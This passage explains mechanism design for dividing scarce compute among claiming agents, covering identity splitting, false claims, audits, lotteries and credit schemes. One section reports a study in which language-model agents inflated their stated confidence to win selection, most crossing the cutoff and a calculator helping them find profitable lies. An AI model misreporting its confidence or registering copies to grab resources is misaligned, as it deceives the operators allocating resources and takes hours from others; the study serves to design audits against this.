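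The gains at one level of supply equal the losses at the other because the Talmud rule is self-dual and a supply of 120 hours leaves 80 hours of claims unmet. An agent therefore has to know whether supply covers more than half of total claims before it can choose a tactic. This is only weak protection if C can keep a second identity registered and use it on days when splitting gets it more hours.

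Zumer and colleagues report a 2007 result by Moreno-Ternero that covers the whole TAL-theta family. A rule in the family resists merging when supply as a fraction of total claims is below *θ*, and it resists splitting when that fraction is above *θ*. When the two are equal it resists both. In the running example the fraction is 0.6, so the rules on either side of that value have opposite weaknesses:

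| Rule | C as one claimant | C as two claimants | A and B apart | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses (*θ* = 0) | 83.3 | 70 | 36.7 | 50 |
| *θ* = 1/3 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Talmud (*θ* = 1/2) | 75 | 66.7 | 45 | 50 |
| Proportional | 66 | 66 | 54 | 54 |
| *θ* = 3/4 | 52.5 | 65 | 67.5 | 60 |
| Equal awards (*θ* = 1) | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

An allocator worried about copies would choose a low *θ*, because agents can then gain by splitting only in severe shortages. But a low *θ* also lets agents gain more by exaggerating. Setting *θ* each time to the ratio of supply to total claims would prevent both splitting and merging, but the result is the proportional rule.

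### Passing claims between agents

Agents can also transfer part of a claim without changing the number of claimants. Under equal awards, suppose C transfers 10 hours of its claim to A, making the claims 40, 60 and 100. Each agent then gets 40 hours. A and C together get 80 hours instead of 75, while B loses 5. A can use its extra 10 hours to do some of C's work.

Ju and colleagues identified the rules that prevent any group from gaining in this way. With at least three claimants, and under a mild limit on how extreme awards can be, every such rule gives each agent the sum of two amounts. The first may depend on who the agent is but not on its own claim, and the second is proportional to its claim. Equal division, the proportional rule and mixtures of the two all have this form.

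A mixed rule might divide 60 of the hours equally and the other 60 in proportion to claims. A, B and C would then get 29, 38 and 53 hours, and no group could raise its total by transferring claims among its members. But if C split in two, its total would rise from 53 hours to 63, because each of its two claimants would get an equal share of the first 60 hours.

The weakness of such mixtures is that they give hours to claimants that ask for nothing. Ju and colleagues proved that a rule immune to transfers also resists splitting and merging if a claimant with a claim of zero gets nothing and its presence does not change what the others get. Among the mixtures, only the proportional rule meets both conditions.

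### When agents choose their claims as well as their number

The proportional rule's immunity depends on the total claim being fixed. Suppose instead that agents want every hour they can get, and that the allocator caps each claim at 120 hours but cannot check it. With one identity each, all three agents claim 120 hours and get 40. If C registers a second identity that also claims 120, each of the four equal claims gets 30 hours, so C gets 60 in total. The same happens under any other rule that allocates the whole supply and treats equal claims equally.

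If C registered ten identities, it would get 100 hours. If A and B also registered ten each, all three would get 40 again. Ashlagi and colleagues' result that unverified claims lead to equal division then applies to identities, so an agent's share depends on how many identities it can register.

Under the proportional rule, the second identity helps C only by letting it exceed the claim ceiling. Two claims of 120 get C the same award as a single claim of 240 would if the allocator accepted it. An allocator that knows which claimants belong to C can therefore limit their combined claim to 120 hours, which reduces C's award to 40 hours. A combined limit is not enough under the equal-awards and Talmud rules, because C could comply by making two claims of 60 and still get 30 hours for each.

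A ceiling can also give honest agents a reason to split under the proportional rule. If supply falls to 80 hours and the ceiling falls with it, the allocator cuts C's true claim of 110 to 80, and C gets 37.6 hours. If C splits the same need into two claims of 55, it avoids the cut and gets 44 hours in total.

### Controlling identities

The most direct defence is to tie every claim to a *principal*, the person or organisation responsible for the agent. All the copies that C starts then count as one claimant, and under equal awards they share 45 hours, however many there are. Docker's shared budgets use a similar idea.

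This shifts the problem to principals, who can register under several names, as a bank can through its subsidiaries. Setting up a company costs more than copying a program, but may still be worthwhile if enough compute is at stake. This shift helps only if principals are actually accountable for their agents. Calleja Cortés and Llerena Garrés (2026), in *Merging-splitting-proofness in financial systems*, found that immunity to splitting conflicts with shareholders' limited liability. A principal that can abandon an account along with its debts has similar protection.

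Even when nobody cheats, someone has to decide what counts as one principal. If A and B are separate projects at the same company, the equal awards rule gives them 75 hours as two claimants and 60 as one. The company will argue that they are separate, and C will disagree. The proportional rule is the only one under which the answer doesn't affect anyone's share.

An allocator can also divide the supply among principals first and let each principal divide its share among its own agents. Extra copies of an agent then bring the principal no extra hours. But agents may care which principal they belong to, because each principal's rule for dividing its share affects what they get.

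*Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (Gallo and Klaus, 2024) studies this kind of choice. In its example, three researchers with claims of 2, 6 and 22 can form groups. A group of at least two receives half of its members' total claims and divides the money by equal awards, with no one getting more than they claimed. A researcher working alone gets nothing. The researcher claiming 22 gets 10 by joining the one claiming 2, 8 by joining the one claiming 6, and 7 if all three work together. A partner with a small claim brings in little money but also takes little. In one stable outcome, the researcher claiming 6 works alone and gets no funding.

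The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose each principal gets 60 percent of its agents' total claims and divides those hours by equal awards. With separate principals, A would get 18 hours and C would get 66. If they shared a principal, it would get 84 hours and give 30 to A and 54 to C. A would therefore want to join C's principal, and C would want to keep A out. Agents within the group would also have a new reason to split, because their principal uses equal awards. Using the proportional rule at both stages would remove these incentives, but the first stage would then add no protection against splitting.

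Charging a fee for every identity avoids the need to know who is behind it, but the fee has to be very high. Suppose *n* agents with unverified claims each get an equal share, *E*/*n*. A second identity raises an agent's total to 2*E*/(*n* + 1), so the gain as a fraction of its original share is

(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

With three agents, the gain is 20 hours, or half of the original 40. With nine agents it is 80 percent of the original share, and with 99 it is 98 percent. A fee that deters splitting must be at least as large as this gain, so in a large group it would take nearly all of an honest agent's share. The allocator could waive the fee for each agent's first identity, but only if it knew which identities belonged to the same agent.

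If the charge were per hour claimed, C would pay the same for one claim of 110 hours as for ten claims of 11, so the charge itself would give it no reason to split or merge.

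## Making false claims costly

Charging agents for each hour they claim gives them no reason to split, and it can also stop them from inflating their claims if false hours cost more than true ones. Ashlagi and colleagues showed that free claims lead to equal division, but left open what happens when agents have to spend something to support a claim. Zumer and colleagues work out which charges make honesty the best choice in that case, and the answer depends on the rule that divides the supply.

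### Charges for true and false hours

Every claim has a true part, up to the agent's need, and sometimes a false part beyond it. In the model, each true hour claimed costs the agent *p<sup>T</sup>* and each false hour costs *p<sup>F</sup>*, which is at least as much. If agent *i* needs *d<sub>i</sub>* hours and claims *c<sub>i</sub>*, it ends up with

*x<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sup>T</sup>* × min(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *d<sub>i</sub>*) − *p<sup>F</sup>* × max(0, *c<sub>i</sub>* − *d<sub>i</sub>*)

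In a court, the first charge is mostly lawyers' fees and the second includes fines. An allocator of compute could ask for a profiling run, which is a short sample of the job, to estimate the total. If the sample takes one hour for every ten claimed, *p<sup>T</sup>* is 0.1. For the penalty, the allocator could audit some jobs afterwards and deduct hours from the later awards of agents that claimed too much. If it audits one job in four and deducts three hours for each false hour it finds, the average penalty is 0.75 hours per false hour.

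The agents in the model want every hour of compute they can get. Charges that keep them honest also work on agents that want only a limited amount, because those agents gain no more from a false claim than the agents in the model do, and lose just as much by claiming too little.

The model assumes that no claim exceeds the supply and that needs add up to more than the supply. When there is enough compute for everyone, each extra hour claimed brings an extra hour under any rule, so a penalty below 1 per false hour does not deter lying. With a supply of 240 hours, A could claim 70 and get them. At a rate of two thirds, the penalty for its 40 false hours would be 26.67. But B and C would still get everything they need.

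### When the honest claim is the best one

An agent that adds a false hour to its claim pays *p<sup>F</sup>* and receives the marginal gain from that hour, so it benefits from lying if the gain exceeds *p<sup>F</sup>*. An agent that leaves out a true hour saves *p<sup>T</sup>* and loses the marginal gain, so it benefits from understating if the gain is less than *p<sup>T</sup>*. Agents therefore inflate their claims if penalties are too low, and honest agents ask for less than they need if proof is too expensive.

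Zumer and colleagues prove that a rule makes honesty the best choice in every shortage exactly when two conditions hold:

- *p<sup>T</sup>* is no more than the rule's smallest marginal gain
- *p<sup>F</sup>* is no less than the rule's largest marginal gain

These conditions are sufficient because a large lie is a series of small steps, none of which benefits the agent. They are also necessary, because if the marginal gain exceeded *p<sup>F</sup>* at some claim, an agent with exactly that need would gain by claiming slightly more. The other agents do not have to be honest, as long as their claims plus the agent's need exceed the supply.

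As explained earlier, every rule for *n* agents has a largest marginal gain of at least 1 − 1/*n*, so no lower false-claim rate can work in every shortage. For a similar reason, the smallest marginal gain is never above 1/*n*. Suppose B and C each claim 120 hours and A raises its claim from 0 to 120. Under a rule that treats equals equally, A's award rises from 0 to 40, an average of one third of an hour per hour claimed, so its marginal gain must be one third or less at some point.

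Treating agents unequally does not help. If all three agents claim 120 hours, at least one gets 40 or less, and the argument applies to that agent.

The table lists the charges that keep agents honest in every shortage.

| Rule | True-claim rate at most | False-claim rate at least |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1 |
| Equal losses, three or more agents | 0 | 1 − 1/*n* |
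| Talmud, three or more agents | 0 | 1 − 1/*n* |
| Contested garment, two agents | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| TAL-1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1 − 1/*n* |

The first four rules work only if proving a claim uses no resources. Under equal awards, an agent above the cap can claim less without losing anything, so it has a reason to do so if proof uses even a little of its resources. Under equal losses, an agent that gets nothing has the same reason to claim less. Under the proportional rule, an agent that claims less always gets less, but the difference is tiny if that agent claims nearly the whole supply and the others claim very little.

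With two agents, the contested-garment rule has the same marginal gain everywhere. If neither claim exceeds the supply, agent *i* gets (*E* + *c<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>j</sub>*)/2, so each extra hour claimed adds half an hour to the agent's allocation. It is the only two-agent rule that works for such a wide range of charges. With three agents, no rule can have a constant marginal gain, because that gain would have to be both at most one third and at least two thirds.

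### Why the switch belongs at one *n*th

TAL-1/*n* is the member of the TAL-theta family with *θ* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of agents. In this family, an agent's marginal gain falls to zero either when it is at the cap or when it alone bears any addition to the shortfall, as C does under the Talmud rule.

Setting *θ* to 1/*n* avoids both problems. The cap applies only if the supply is less than the fraction *θ* of total claims, and *n* claims that are each no larger than the supply can't total more than *n* times the supply, so the cap never applies. Zumer and colleagues also show that at least two agents share the losses unless one of them claims the entire supply. A higher *θ* would trigger the cap when all agents claim the maximum, while a lower one would leave an agent that receives the fraction *θ* of its claim with a marginal gain below 1/*n*.

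TAL-1/*n* therefore works for every pair of charges that can be handled by any rule whose awards vary smoothly with claims, apart from a few kinks. With three or more agents, it is the only member of its family that does. It is not known whether some rule outside the family does equally well.

If the charges are exactly at the limits, an agent may do equally well with an honest claim or a false one. Under TAL-1/*n*, slightly lowering the true-claim rate and slightly raising the false-claim rate makes honesty the only best choice. No charges can achieve this under equal awards, because an agent above the cap gets the same award for many different claims.

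### TAL-1/3 in the running example

When all three agents claim honestly, TAL-1/3 gives A 10 hours, B 30 hours and C 80 hours. A gets a third of its claim, and B and C each get 30 hours less than they claim.

If B claims 120 hours instead of 60, the common loss of B and C rises from 30 hours to 60. B then gets 60 hours instead of 30, C's share falls to 50, and A keeps its 10. At a false-claim rate of two thirds, the penalty for B's 60 false hours is 40 hours, so B loses 10 hours overall. At a rate of 0.4, the penalty is 24 hours and B gains 6 overall.

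A has more to gain. It can raise its award from 10 to 55 by claiming 120 hours, but 90 of those hours are false. At a rate of two thirds, the penalty is 60, which is more than the 45 it gains.

The drawback is that when A claims honestly, it gets only 10 of the 30 hours it needs, compared with 15 under the Talmud rule and all 30 under equal awards. A also has to use part of its award to prove its need. This takes 3 hours at a true-claim rate of 0.1 and all 10 at the maximum rate of one third.

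The drawback grows with the number of agents. With 100 agents, *θ* is 0.01 and the rule is very close to equal losses. Proof may then take at most 0.01 of an hour per hour claimed, and the false-claim rate must be at least 0.99. The range of workable charges is barely wider than under the proportional rule.

A low *θ* helps against splitting. If C splits in two and the allocator lowers *θ* to one quarter because there are now four claimants, C still loses 10 hours.

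### The worst case and the actual case

The limits so far apply to every possible set of needs and every supply. In a particular case, a rule may work with charges that would fail in other cases. The next table gives the limits for one such case, with needs of 30, 60 and 110 and a supply of 120, assuming the other two agents are honest.

| Rule | True-claim rate at most | False-claim rate at least |
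|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1 |
| Equal losses | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Talmud | 0 | 0.50 |
| TAL-1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The proportional rule does almost as well here as TAL-1/3. Its limits are C's marginal gain of 0.27 and A's of 0.51. An allocator considering only this case would have little reason to give up the proportional rule, especially as it gives A 18 hours instead of 10.

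But the allocator does not know the needs, so it cannot know which charges are sufficient. If the supply rose to 190 hours and the needs stayed the same, A's marginal gain under the proportional rule would be 0.81, and a false-claim rate of 0.51 would no longer deter it. With TAL-1/3, a rate of two thirds is enough in any shortage. TAL-1/*n* therefore lets the allocator set the charges once, before it knows anything about the jobs. This advantage is smaller if past jobs give the allocator a good idea of the range of needs.

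Failing the test for honesty is also not always harmful. Under equal awards with a small proof requirement, B and C can each spend less time on proof by claiming only 45 hours, which is what they would get anyway. If A claims 30, the awards are still 30, 45 and 45. At a true-claim rate of 0.1, the agents spend 12 hours on proof instead of 20. However, the allocator can't see the shortage, because the claims add up to exactly the 120 hours available. B and C can also only do this if they know roughly where the cap will be.

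### The price of proving honest claims

Even when nobody lies, proving claims uses up *p<sup>T</sup>* hours for every hour of need. The three agents need 200 hours in total, so a true-claim rate of 0.1 uses up 20 of the 120 hours available, and a rate of one third uses up 66.67, more than half the supply.

Raising the penalty for false claims can also increase the burden on honest ones. For example, stricter evidence requirements mean longer profiling runs for everyone. Zumer and colleagues represent this by letting *p<sup>T</sup>*, the burden on true claims, rise with *p<sup>F</sup>*, the penalty for false ones. The allocator should then set *p<sup>F</sup>* as low as it can without encouraging lies. No rule can guarantee honesty in every shortage if *p<sup>F</sup>* is below 1 − 1/*n*. TAL-1/*n* guarantees it at exactly that level, so no rule that keeps agents honest wastes less on proof.

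If the true-claim rate is a fixed fraction of the false-claim rate, TAL-1/*n* can keep agents honest only when that fraction is at most 1/(*n* − 1). With three agents, proving a true hour can cost at most half as much as claiming a false one. With ten, it can cost at most a ninth as much.

Zumer and colleagues compare only rules that keep agents honest. An allocator could instead require no proof, let every agent claim 120 hours and give each one 40. Under TAL-1/3 with a true-claim rate of 0.1, the agents have 7, 24 and 69 hours left after proving their claims, or 100 in total. Equal division delivers 110 useful hours, because A wastes 10, so it is better if all hours up to an agent's need are equally valuable. But if C's hours are worth 3 points each and the others' are worth 1, equal division produces 190 points and TAL-1/3 produces 238. Spending hours on proof is therefore worthwhile only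 if the large jobs are valuable enough.

### Penalties of other shapes

The results assume that the resources an agent spends on a claim rise in proportion to the hours claimed. A profiling run may instead take a fixed number of hours. If every run took 12 hours, A would do better to claim nothing than to spend 12 hours to receive 10.

Audits may also catch large exaggerations more easily than small ones. The first few false hours then carry almost no expected penalty, while each gains the agent at least a third of an hour under TAL-1/3, so every agent has a reason to exaggerate a little. Under equal awards, B and C would still have no reason to do so.

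The ranking of the rules changes completely if the allocator's only penalty is to take away the award. Suppose it checks claims before the agents use their hours and gives nothing to an agent it catches lying. To deter A, the allocator must check with a high enough probability that A's average award from lying is no more than its honest award. The table leaves out the resources needed to prove claims.

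| Rule | A's honest award | A's award if it claims 120 | Chance of a check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Proportional | 18 | 49.7 | 64% |
| Talmud | 15 | 45 | 67% |
| TAL-1/3 | 10 | 55 | 82% |
| Equal losses | 3.3 | 63.3 | 95% |

Equal awards is now the easiest rule to enforce and TAL-1/3 is one of the hardest. An agent that would get only 10 hours for an honest report has little to lose by lying. The case for TAL-1/*n* therefore depends on penalties that grow with the size of the lie and can exceed the award.

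### How often to audit

Larger penalties allow fewer audits. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, calculate how many are needed when the allocator announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. Their main example is a benefit programme in which applicants may hide their savings. Each type of applicant receives a fixed payment, and an applicant that falsely reports type *k* can expect

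pay(*k*) − (chance of an audit) × penalty(*k*)

Suppose an operator sorts jobs into three classes that receive 10, 30 and 80 hours of compute. An agent with a small job gets 10 hours if it is honest, so audits must reduce the expected value of a false claim to 10 hours. If the penalty is twice the award, the operator has to audit about 33 percent of claims in the middle class and 44 percent in the top class. If the penalty is ten times the award, those rates fall to about 7 and 9 percent. The operator never has to audit claims in the lowest class.

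These rates leave an agent with a small job indifferent between honesty and lying. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the allocator, so the actual rates must be slightly higher. In their model, agents below a threshold type lie and those above it are honest. The allocator sets the threshold by weighing the damage from false claims against the cost of audits. Under their assumptions, a higher penalty never makes the allocator worse off, and the allocator gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before deciding how often to audit.

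Their payments are fixed for each class, while awards in a claims problem also depend on what others claim. But the calculation shows why penalties limited to one award are so weak. An allocator that wants to audit only a few claims needs penalties larger than the award, which it can collect only from later awards. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) develops this possibility for repeated allocation.

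### Checking a claim before the award

Sometimes the supply cannot be divided. Suppose the 120 hours come as a single block on one machine, which only one agent can have. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this kind of problem. Each agent wants the block and knows how valuable its work would be to the allocator. The allocator can learn the true value by spending resources on a check, but cannot charge the agents money.

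The allocator could always check the agent that reports the highest value and withhold the block of compute if the report is false. That would keep the agents honest, but if a check costs more than the highest reported value, the allocator does better to give the block to an agent without checking.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that in the best procedure, the allocator picks one *favoured agent* in advance. If no other agent reports a value above a threshold, the favoured agent gets the block without a check. Otherwise, the allocator subtracts the cost of checking each agent from the value that agent reports, checks the agent with the highest result, and gives it the block if its report is true.

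If A is the favoured agent, it has no reason to lie. When B and C are both below the threshold, A gets the block whatever it reports. When at least one of them is above the threshold, A can win only with a report that the allocator will check. B and C also cannot gain by lying, because neither can win without a check.

To find the threshold, the allocator compares giving A the block unchecked with checking to find the best candidate. Suppose each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points and a check reduces the payoff by 2 points. A's value is 50 on average. If B reports 20, choosing the better of A and B is worth 52 on average, or 50 after the check, which is no improvement. The allocator should therefore check only when B or C reports more than 20. Both report less than that in 4 percent of cases. If a check reduces the payoff by 8 points, the cutoff rises to 40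 and the allocator can skip the check in 16 percent of cases.

The allocator should favour an agent that takes a lot of effort to check, has a high expected value or has a fairly predictable value. The favoured agent may still rarely win. In one of the paper's examples, it gets the good slightly more than 1 percent of the time, because its rival takes little effort to check and nearly always reports a value above the threshold.

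Checking claims before the award works well because a liar loses everything. A check afterwards may come too late to recover hours that the agent has already used. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) assumes that the allocator learns the winner's true value without using any resources, but can destroy only a fixed fraction of what the winner gained. If the allocator always chose the highest report, all agents would report the maximum. An agent with a low value would almost never win honestly, so it would rather lie and keep part of the prize than get nothing.

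The allocator has to let agents with low values win sometimes. If it can take back only 40 percent of the winner's gain, an agent that reports the lowest value must win at least 60 percent as often as one that reports the highest. With few agents, the best procedure gives the prize to the agent with the highest report, but treats all very high reports as equal and all very low reports as equal. With many agents, it shortlists every agent whose report is above a threshold, adds a random selection of the others, and picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Beyond a certain number, additional agents don't help the allocator.

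### Using lotteries to avoid wasted effort

Some false claims use up resources even if nobody checks them. An agent might have to build a padded benchmark to make its job look larger or more important, which uses compute without improving the job. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, take the cost of exaggerating as given and ask how the allocator should respond. In their model, agents compete for one or more identical items, and each unit by which an agent raises its signal above the truth costs it a fraction *η* of an item's value. The allocator wants to give items to the most deserving agents but also cares about the agents' welfare, which exaggeration reduces.

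As in the model of Zumer and colleagues, an agent inflates its signal when the marginal gain exceeds the cost. Suppose two agents compete for one item, *η* is 1, and the chance that an agent's merit is below *m* is *m*<sup>2</sup>, for *m* between 0 and 1. If the item goes to the more deserving agent, an agent with merit *m* wins with probability *m*<sup>2</sup>. Raising its apparent merit then increases its chance of winning at a rate of 2*m*. Any agent with merit above one half would inflate its signal, because this rate exceeds the cost.

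In this example, the best procedure ranks agents with low merit strictly, because they would lose more by inflating their signals than they could gain. For agents in the middle, it uses a lottery in which the chance of winning rises with the signal just slowly enough that they don't gain by inflating it. It also ranks agents with high merit strictly, even though they will inflate their signals.

A lottery among middling agents sometimes gives the item to the less deserving of two, but it removes their reason to inflate their claims. Agents at the top can then inflate less and still stand out from them. Li and Qiu find that the allocator should either remove the reason to inflate entirely or rank agents strictly and accept the inflation, and that randomising only enough to remove some of the waste is never best.

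When there are many agents and enough items for a fixed share of them, the lottery should be held among agents near the cutoff. An operator with 1,000 slots for 4,000 agents would accept the clearest cases and draw lots among those ranked near 1,000th. Agents just above and below the cutoff are almost equally deserving, so choosing among them at random does little harm, while a strict cutoff would give them all a strong reason to inflate their signals. When many agents compete for a single item, the best contest approaches one in which the highest signal wins. A small lottery near the top is still worthwhile however many agents compete, because agents there would put the most effort into inflating their signals.

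### Audited scores for language-model agents

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies audits to language-model agents that compete for selection. Each agent produces a candidate, such as a set of documents found on the web, and reports how likely it is to be relevant. The platform forwards only the candidates with the highest reported probabilities, so an agent that benefits from selection has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

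A familiar remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an agent its highest average score when it reports the probability it believes. Zhou and colleagues use the Brier score, 1 − (*r* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the report and *y* is 1 if the candidate is relevant and 0 if it is not. Exaggerating by *d* lowers the average score by only *d*<sup>2</sup>. If an agent is 0.1 short of the cutoff, exaggerating enough to cross it lowers the average score by little more than 0.01, so even a small benefit from selection makes the lie worthwhile. Like audits that catch only large exaggerations, the Brier score does little to deter small ones.

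Their *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism* (APSM) adjusts an agent's payoff in four ways:

- It deducts the benefit the agent gets from being selected.
- It charges the agent for the value that the other agents lose because it takes part.
- It credits a selected agent if its candidate turns out to be relevant.
- It adds the Brier score.

The first adjustment removes the direct reward for exaggeration. The next two tie the agent's payoff to the total value of the selection, calculated from its own belief and the other agents' reports. If the agent reports honestly, the platform chooses the selection that maximises this total, so a false report cannot raise it. The score then makes the honest report strictly better than any other report that leads to the same selection.

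The platform does not have to check every candidate. It audits each with a fixed probability that does not depend on the report, and divides the credit and the score by that probability. If it audits one candidate in ten, each audited result counts ten times. The average payoff is the same as with full audits, so an agent that cares only about averages still does best by reporting honestly.

Zhou and colleagues tested the incentives on 200 web-search queries with six agents, two each based on the models Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform selected two of the six. When selection was rewarded, agents raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request to report again. Of the agents initially below the cutoff, 95.8 percent moved above it. Adding the Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent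 still crossed the cutoff.

In a second test, the agents could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report without marking the best one. With the Brier score alone, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff, so the calculator seems to have helped them find profitable lies. Under APSM, 0.8 percent did. The figure was 2.1 percent under a simpler mechanism that deducts the benefit of selection and adds the score but leaves out the other two adjustments.

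The simpler mechanism also made the same selection that honest reports would have produced for 92.5 percent of queries, compared with 85.5 percent for APSM. Most of the improvement therefore comes from deducting the benefit. The other two adjustments are more useful when agents calculate badly. In simulations where a program chose the reports and random errors distorted its payoff estimates, APSM reduced the share of errors that changed the selection, from 18.6 percent to 11.2 percent. Neither mechanism was tested on language models without a calculator, so there is no evidence that the models would report honestly under either one unaided.

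Rare audits make payoffs less predictable. At an audit rate of 10 percent, payoffs varied 15 times as much as with full audits in the web-search task, and 30 times as much in a second task on database faults. A risk-averse agent might not respond as the theory predicts. The platform also needs to know exactly how much agents value selection. When its estimate was off by 5 percent, APSM reproduced the honest selection only 46.5 percent of the time, and the simpler mechanism did so about 15 percent of the time.

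Dividing compute adds two difficulties. The mechanism takes back the whole benefit of being selected, so agents need something to give up other than the hours they have just received, such as credits. The platform also has to audit candidates it did not select. That is easy for a set of documents that already exists, but auditing a compute job can mean running it, when there were not enough hours to run it in the first place.

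## Repeated rounds, uncertain needs and several resources

Operators usually divide a cluster's compute repeatedly, every hour or every day, as jobs finish and new ones start. Needs therefore change between rounds, and the allocator can take earlier awards into account. Suppose two agents share 10 hours of compute a day. On the first day one agent needs 10 hours and the other needs none, and on the second day both need 10. If the allocator treats each day separately and splits the hours equally between the agents that need them, the first agent gets 10 hours and then 5, while the second gets 0 and then 5, for totals of 15 and 5. If it counts past use, it gives the second agent all 10 hours on the second day, and both totals are 10.

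If each day is treated separately, satiable agents still do best by claiming honestly, because today's claim doesn't affect tomorrow's award. But the results can be very unequal over time. An example in *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) fits a supply of 120 hours a day, to which A, B and C each contribute 40. A and B need 80 hours on each of three days. C needs nothing for two days and 240 hours on the third. Each agent needs 240 hours in total, but equal awards gives A and B 160 each and C only 40, because A and B use C's hours on the first two days and don't return them on the third.

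### Gaining by claiming too little

The simplest way to count past use is to apply equal awards to running totals. Each day, the allocator gives hours to the agents with the lowest totals, up to their claims. Computer scientists call this dynamic max-min fairness. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) shows that an agent can gain under this rule by claiming less than it needs. The table scales one of the paper's examples to 120 hours a day. Each agent that needs compute on a given day could use all 120 hours, and the table lists awards in the order A, B, C.

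| Day | Agents in need | Awards if A is honest | Awards if A claims 0 on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 60, 60, 0 | 0, 120, 0 |
| 2 | A and C | 30, 0, 90 | 60, 0, 60 |
| 3 | A and B | 45, 75, 0 | 90, 30, 0 |
| Total | | 135, 135, 90 | 150, 150, 60 |

A claims nothing on the first day, so it starts the second with a total of zero, like C, and gets half the supply instead of a quarter. On the third day, B's total is far ahead because it had the whole cluster on the first, so A gets most of the hours. A and B each end up with 15 more hours, all of which come out of C's share.

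Fikioris and colleagues prove that no agent can raise its total by more than half in this way. They compare each agent's total with what it would have been if A had been honest, and add up the gains of all agents that are ahead. This sum grows only on days when A understates its need, and then by at most the hours A would have received for an honest claim, so it never exceeds A's honest total. If A gets more hours on some day than it would have if honest, another agent gets fewer, and because the rule evens out totals, that agent must be at least as far ahead as A. A's gain is therefore at most half the sum, and so at most half its honest total. The largest gain they found is about 41 percent, in examples with many agents.

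Claiming too much never helps a satiable agent under this rule. The extra hours sit idle but still count as past use, which lowers the agent's priority later. Claiming too little is risky because A has to know the coming days' needs to benefit from it. If its work had ended after the second day, the false claim would have left it with 60 hours instead of 90.

Running totals can also penalise an agent for using its own share. Suppose A needs 40 hours on the first day and nobody else needs any. On the second day all three agents could use the whole supply. The rule brings every total to 53.3 hours, so A gets only 13.3 hours on the second day. If it had stayed out of the pool and used only its own machines, it would have had 40 hours on both days. A borrowed nothing, since the other 80 hours on the first day went unused, but the rule treats it as if it were in debt, so it might leave the pool.

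### Credits for hours lent

A credit scheme distinguishes between hours an agent borrowed and hours it merely used. In 2023 Midhul Vuppalapati and others proposed one for computer clusters called *Karma*. It guarantees each agent a fixed fraction of its own share and gives the remaining hours first to agents with low running totals. An agent earns credits when others use hours it gave up and loses them when it borrows. With a guaranteed fraction of zero, Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness. An agent can be left worse off than if it had not taken part whenever the fraction is below one.

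Zahedi and Freeman define what a credit scheme should achieve. In their model, agents are satiable, their needs vary, and each contributes a fixed number of hours per round. They call a rule *credit fair* if some system of credits, starting from zero, meets five conditions:

- A lender loses no credits and gains at most one per hour it leaves unused, while a borrower gains none and loses at most one per hour borrowed.
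- An agent gains at least one credit for each of its hours that others put to use.
- The total number of credits never grows.
- An agent that claims enough gets at least its own share, minus any credits it owes.
- No agent gets more than its share adjusted for credits while another agent with an unmet claim gets less than its own adjusted share.

Their rule, *LendRecoup*, satisfies all five. In a shortage, it first meets claims up to each agent's adjusted share, which is its share plus any credits or minus any debts, with a minimum of zero. If hours are left over, they go to agents with unmet claims, starting with those whose running totals are lowest relative to their shares. If the claims, capped at the adjusted shares, add up to more than the supply, the rule applies equal awards to them, weighted by the agents' shares. In the three-day example, C has 80 credits by the third day, so its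 adjusted share is 120 hours. It gets the whole supply, which leaves all three agents with totals of 120 hours.

When claims fall short of the supply, the rule assigns the unclaimed hours to agents that claimed little, so those agents earn no credits for hours nobody wanted. In the example where only A worked on the first day, all credits stay at zero and each agent gets 40 hours on the second day. An honest agent never does worse under any efficient, credit-fair rule than it would alone.

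Zahedi and Freeman distinguish two kinds of strategy-proofness. *Full* strategy-proofness means that no series of false claims can raise an agent's total over all rounds. *Online* strategy-proofness means only that an agent cannot gain in the current round by lying in it, given what has already happened. LendRecoup is online strategy-proof, so an agent that ignores the future has no reason to lie. It is not fully strategy-proof, and they prove that no anonymous, efficient and credit-fair rule can be.

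The proof uses a five-day example, which the next table scales to 120 hours a day. The numbers are again in the order A, B, C, and each agent's own share is 40 hours a day.

| Day | Needs | Awards if A is honest | Awards if A claims 0 on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 120, 0 | 40, 80, 0 | 0, 120, 0 |
| 2 | 80, 0, 80 | 40, 0, 80 | 60, 0, 60 |
| 3 | 0, 40, 80 | 0, 40, 80 | 0, 40, 80 |
| 4 | 0, 40, 80 | 0, 40, 80 | 0, 40, 80 |
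| 5 | 120, 80, 0 | 80, 40, 0 | 120, 0, 0 |

An efficient, anonymous and credit-fair rule has to give these awards. If A is honest, B borrows 40 hours on the first day and repays them on the second, so B is entitled to its own 40 on the fifth. If A claims nothing on the first day, B borrows 80 hours and still owes 40 on the fifth day, when A needs the whole supply. By lying, A gives up 40 hours on the first day but gets 20 more on the second and 40 more on the fifth, so it ends with 180 hours instead of 160. C loses the 20 hours that A gains.

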